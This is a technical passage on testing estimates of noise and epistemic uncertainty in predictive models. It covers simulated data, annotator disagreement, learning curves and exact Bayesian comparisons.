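Simulated data allow the most complete test. An analyst can keep the real inputs, replace the outcomes with values from a known function, and add noise of known variance. Both estimates then have a known target, and the analyst can change the noise to see which estimate responds. In a linear regression with five coefficients and 200 records, extra noise with a variance of 4 should raise the noise estimate by 4 and the epistemic estimate by about 0.1 on average. The known function should have a different structure from the fitted model in at least some runs, or the test will miss the effects of misspecification. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. Christensen and colleagues cite image segmentation work by Kahl and colleagues (2024), who found that separation on simulated data did not consistently carry over to real data.

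Repeated labels test the noise estimate on real data. For numerical outcomes, half the squared difference between two independent measurements of the same input is an unbiased estimate of the noise variance. For categories, there is an equally simple check. If Θₖ is the true probability of category k, two independent annotators disagree with probability

Σₖ Θₖ(1 − Θₖ)

which is the label-by-label noise term summed over categories. If pairs of annotators disagree 18% of the time, the average noise estimate should be close to 0.18. This works with only two labels per input, whereas the entropy of a few labels is too low on average. The annotators must judge independently and resemble the people who labelled the training data.

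To test the epistemic estimate with a learning curve, the analyst trains on a quarter, half and all of the data, and checks that the noise estimate levels off while the epistemic estimate falls. By the law of total variance, the expected fall in the epistemic term equals the expected squared change in the mean forecast. If the average estimate drops from 0.10 to 0.05 when the training set doubles, the forecasts should have moved by a mean square of about 0.05. If the mean square is 0.5, the estimate was far too small. All forecasts from one training run share the same data, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with several random halves. For networks, it is best to use the average of a large ensemble, because random differences between training runs also move the forecasts.

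The last check is to compare the estimates with an exact answer on a problem small enough to have one. Fifteen candidate predictors give 32,768 possible regressions, and a computer can weight every one of them if their marginal likelihoods have a closed formula. For a neural network, a small version sampled with HMC can serve as the reference. The comparison should cover the size of the variance as well as how it ranks the inputs. Grünefeld and colleagues compared their shortcut with Markov chain samples on small classification problems and found rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.99, but even a perfect rank correlation would not establish that the variance is the right size, as Young's linear ensembles showed.
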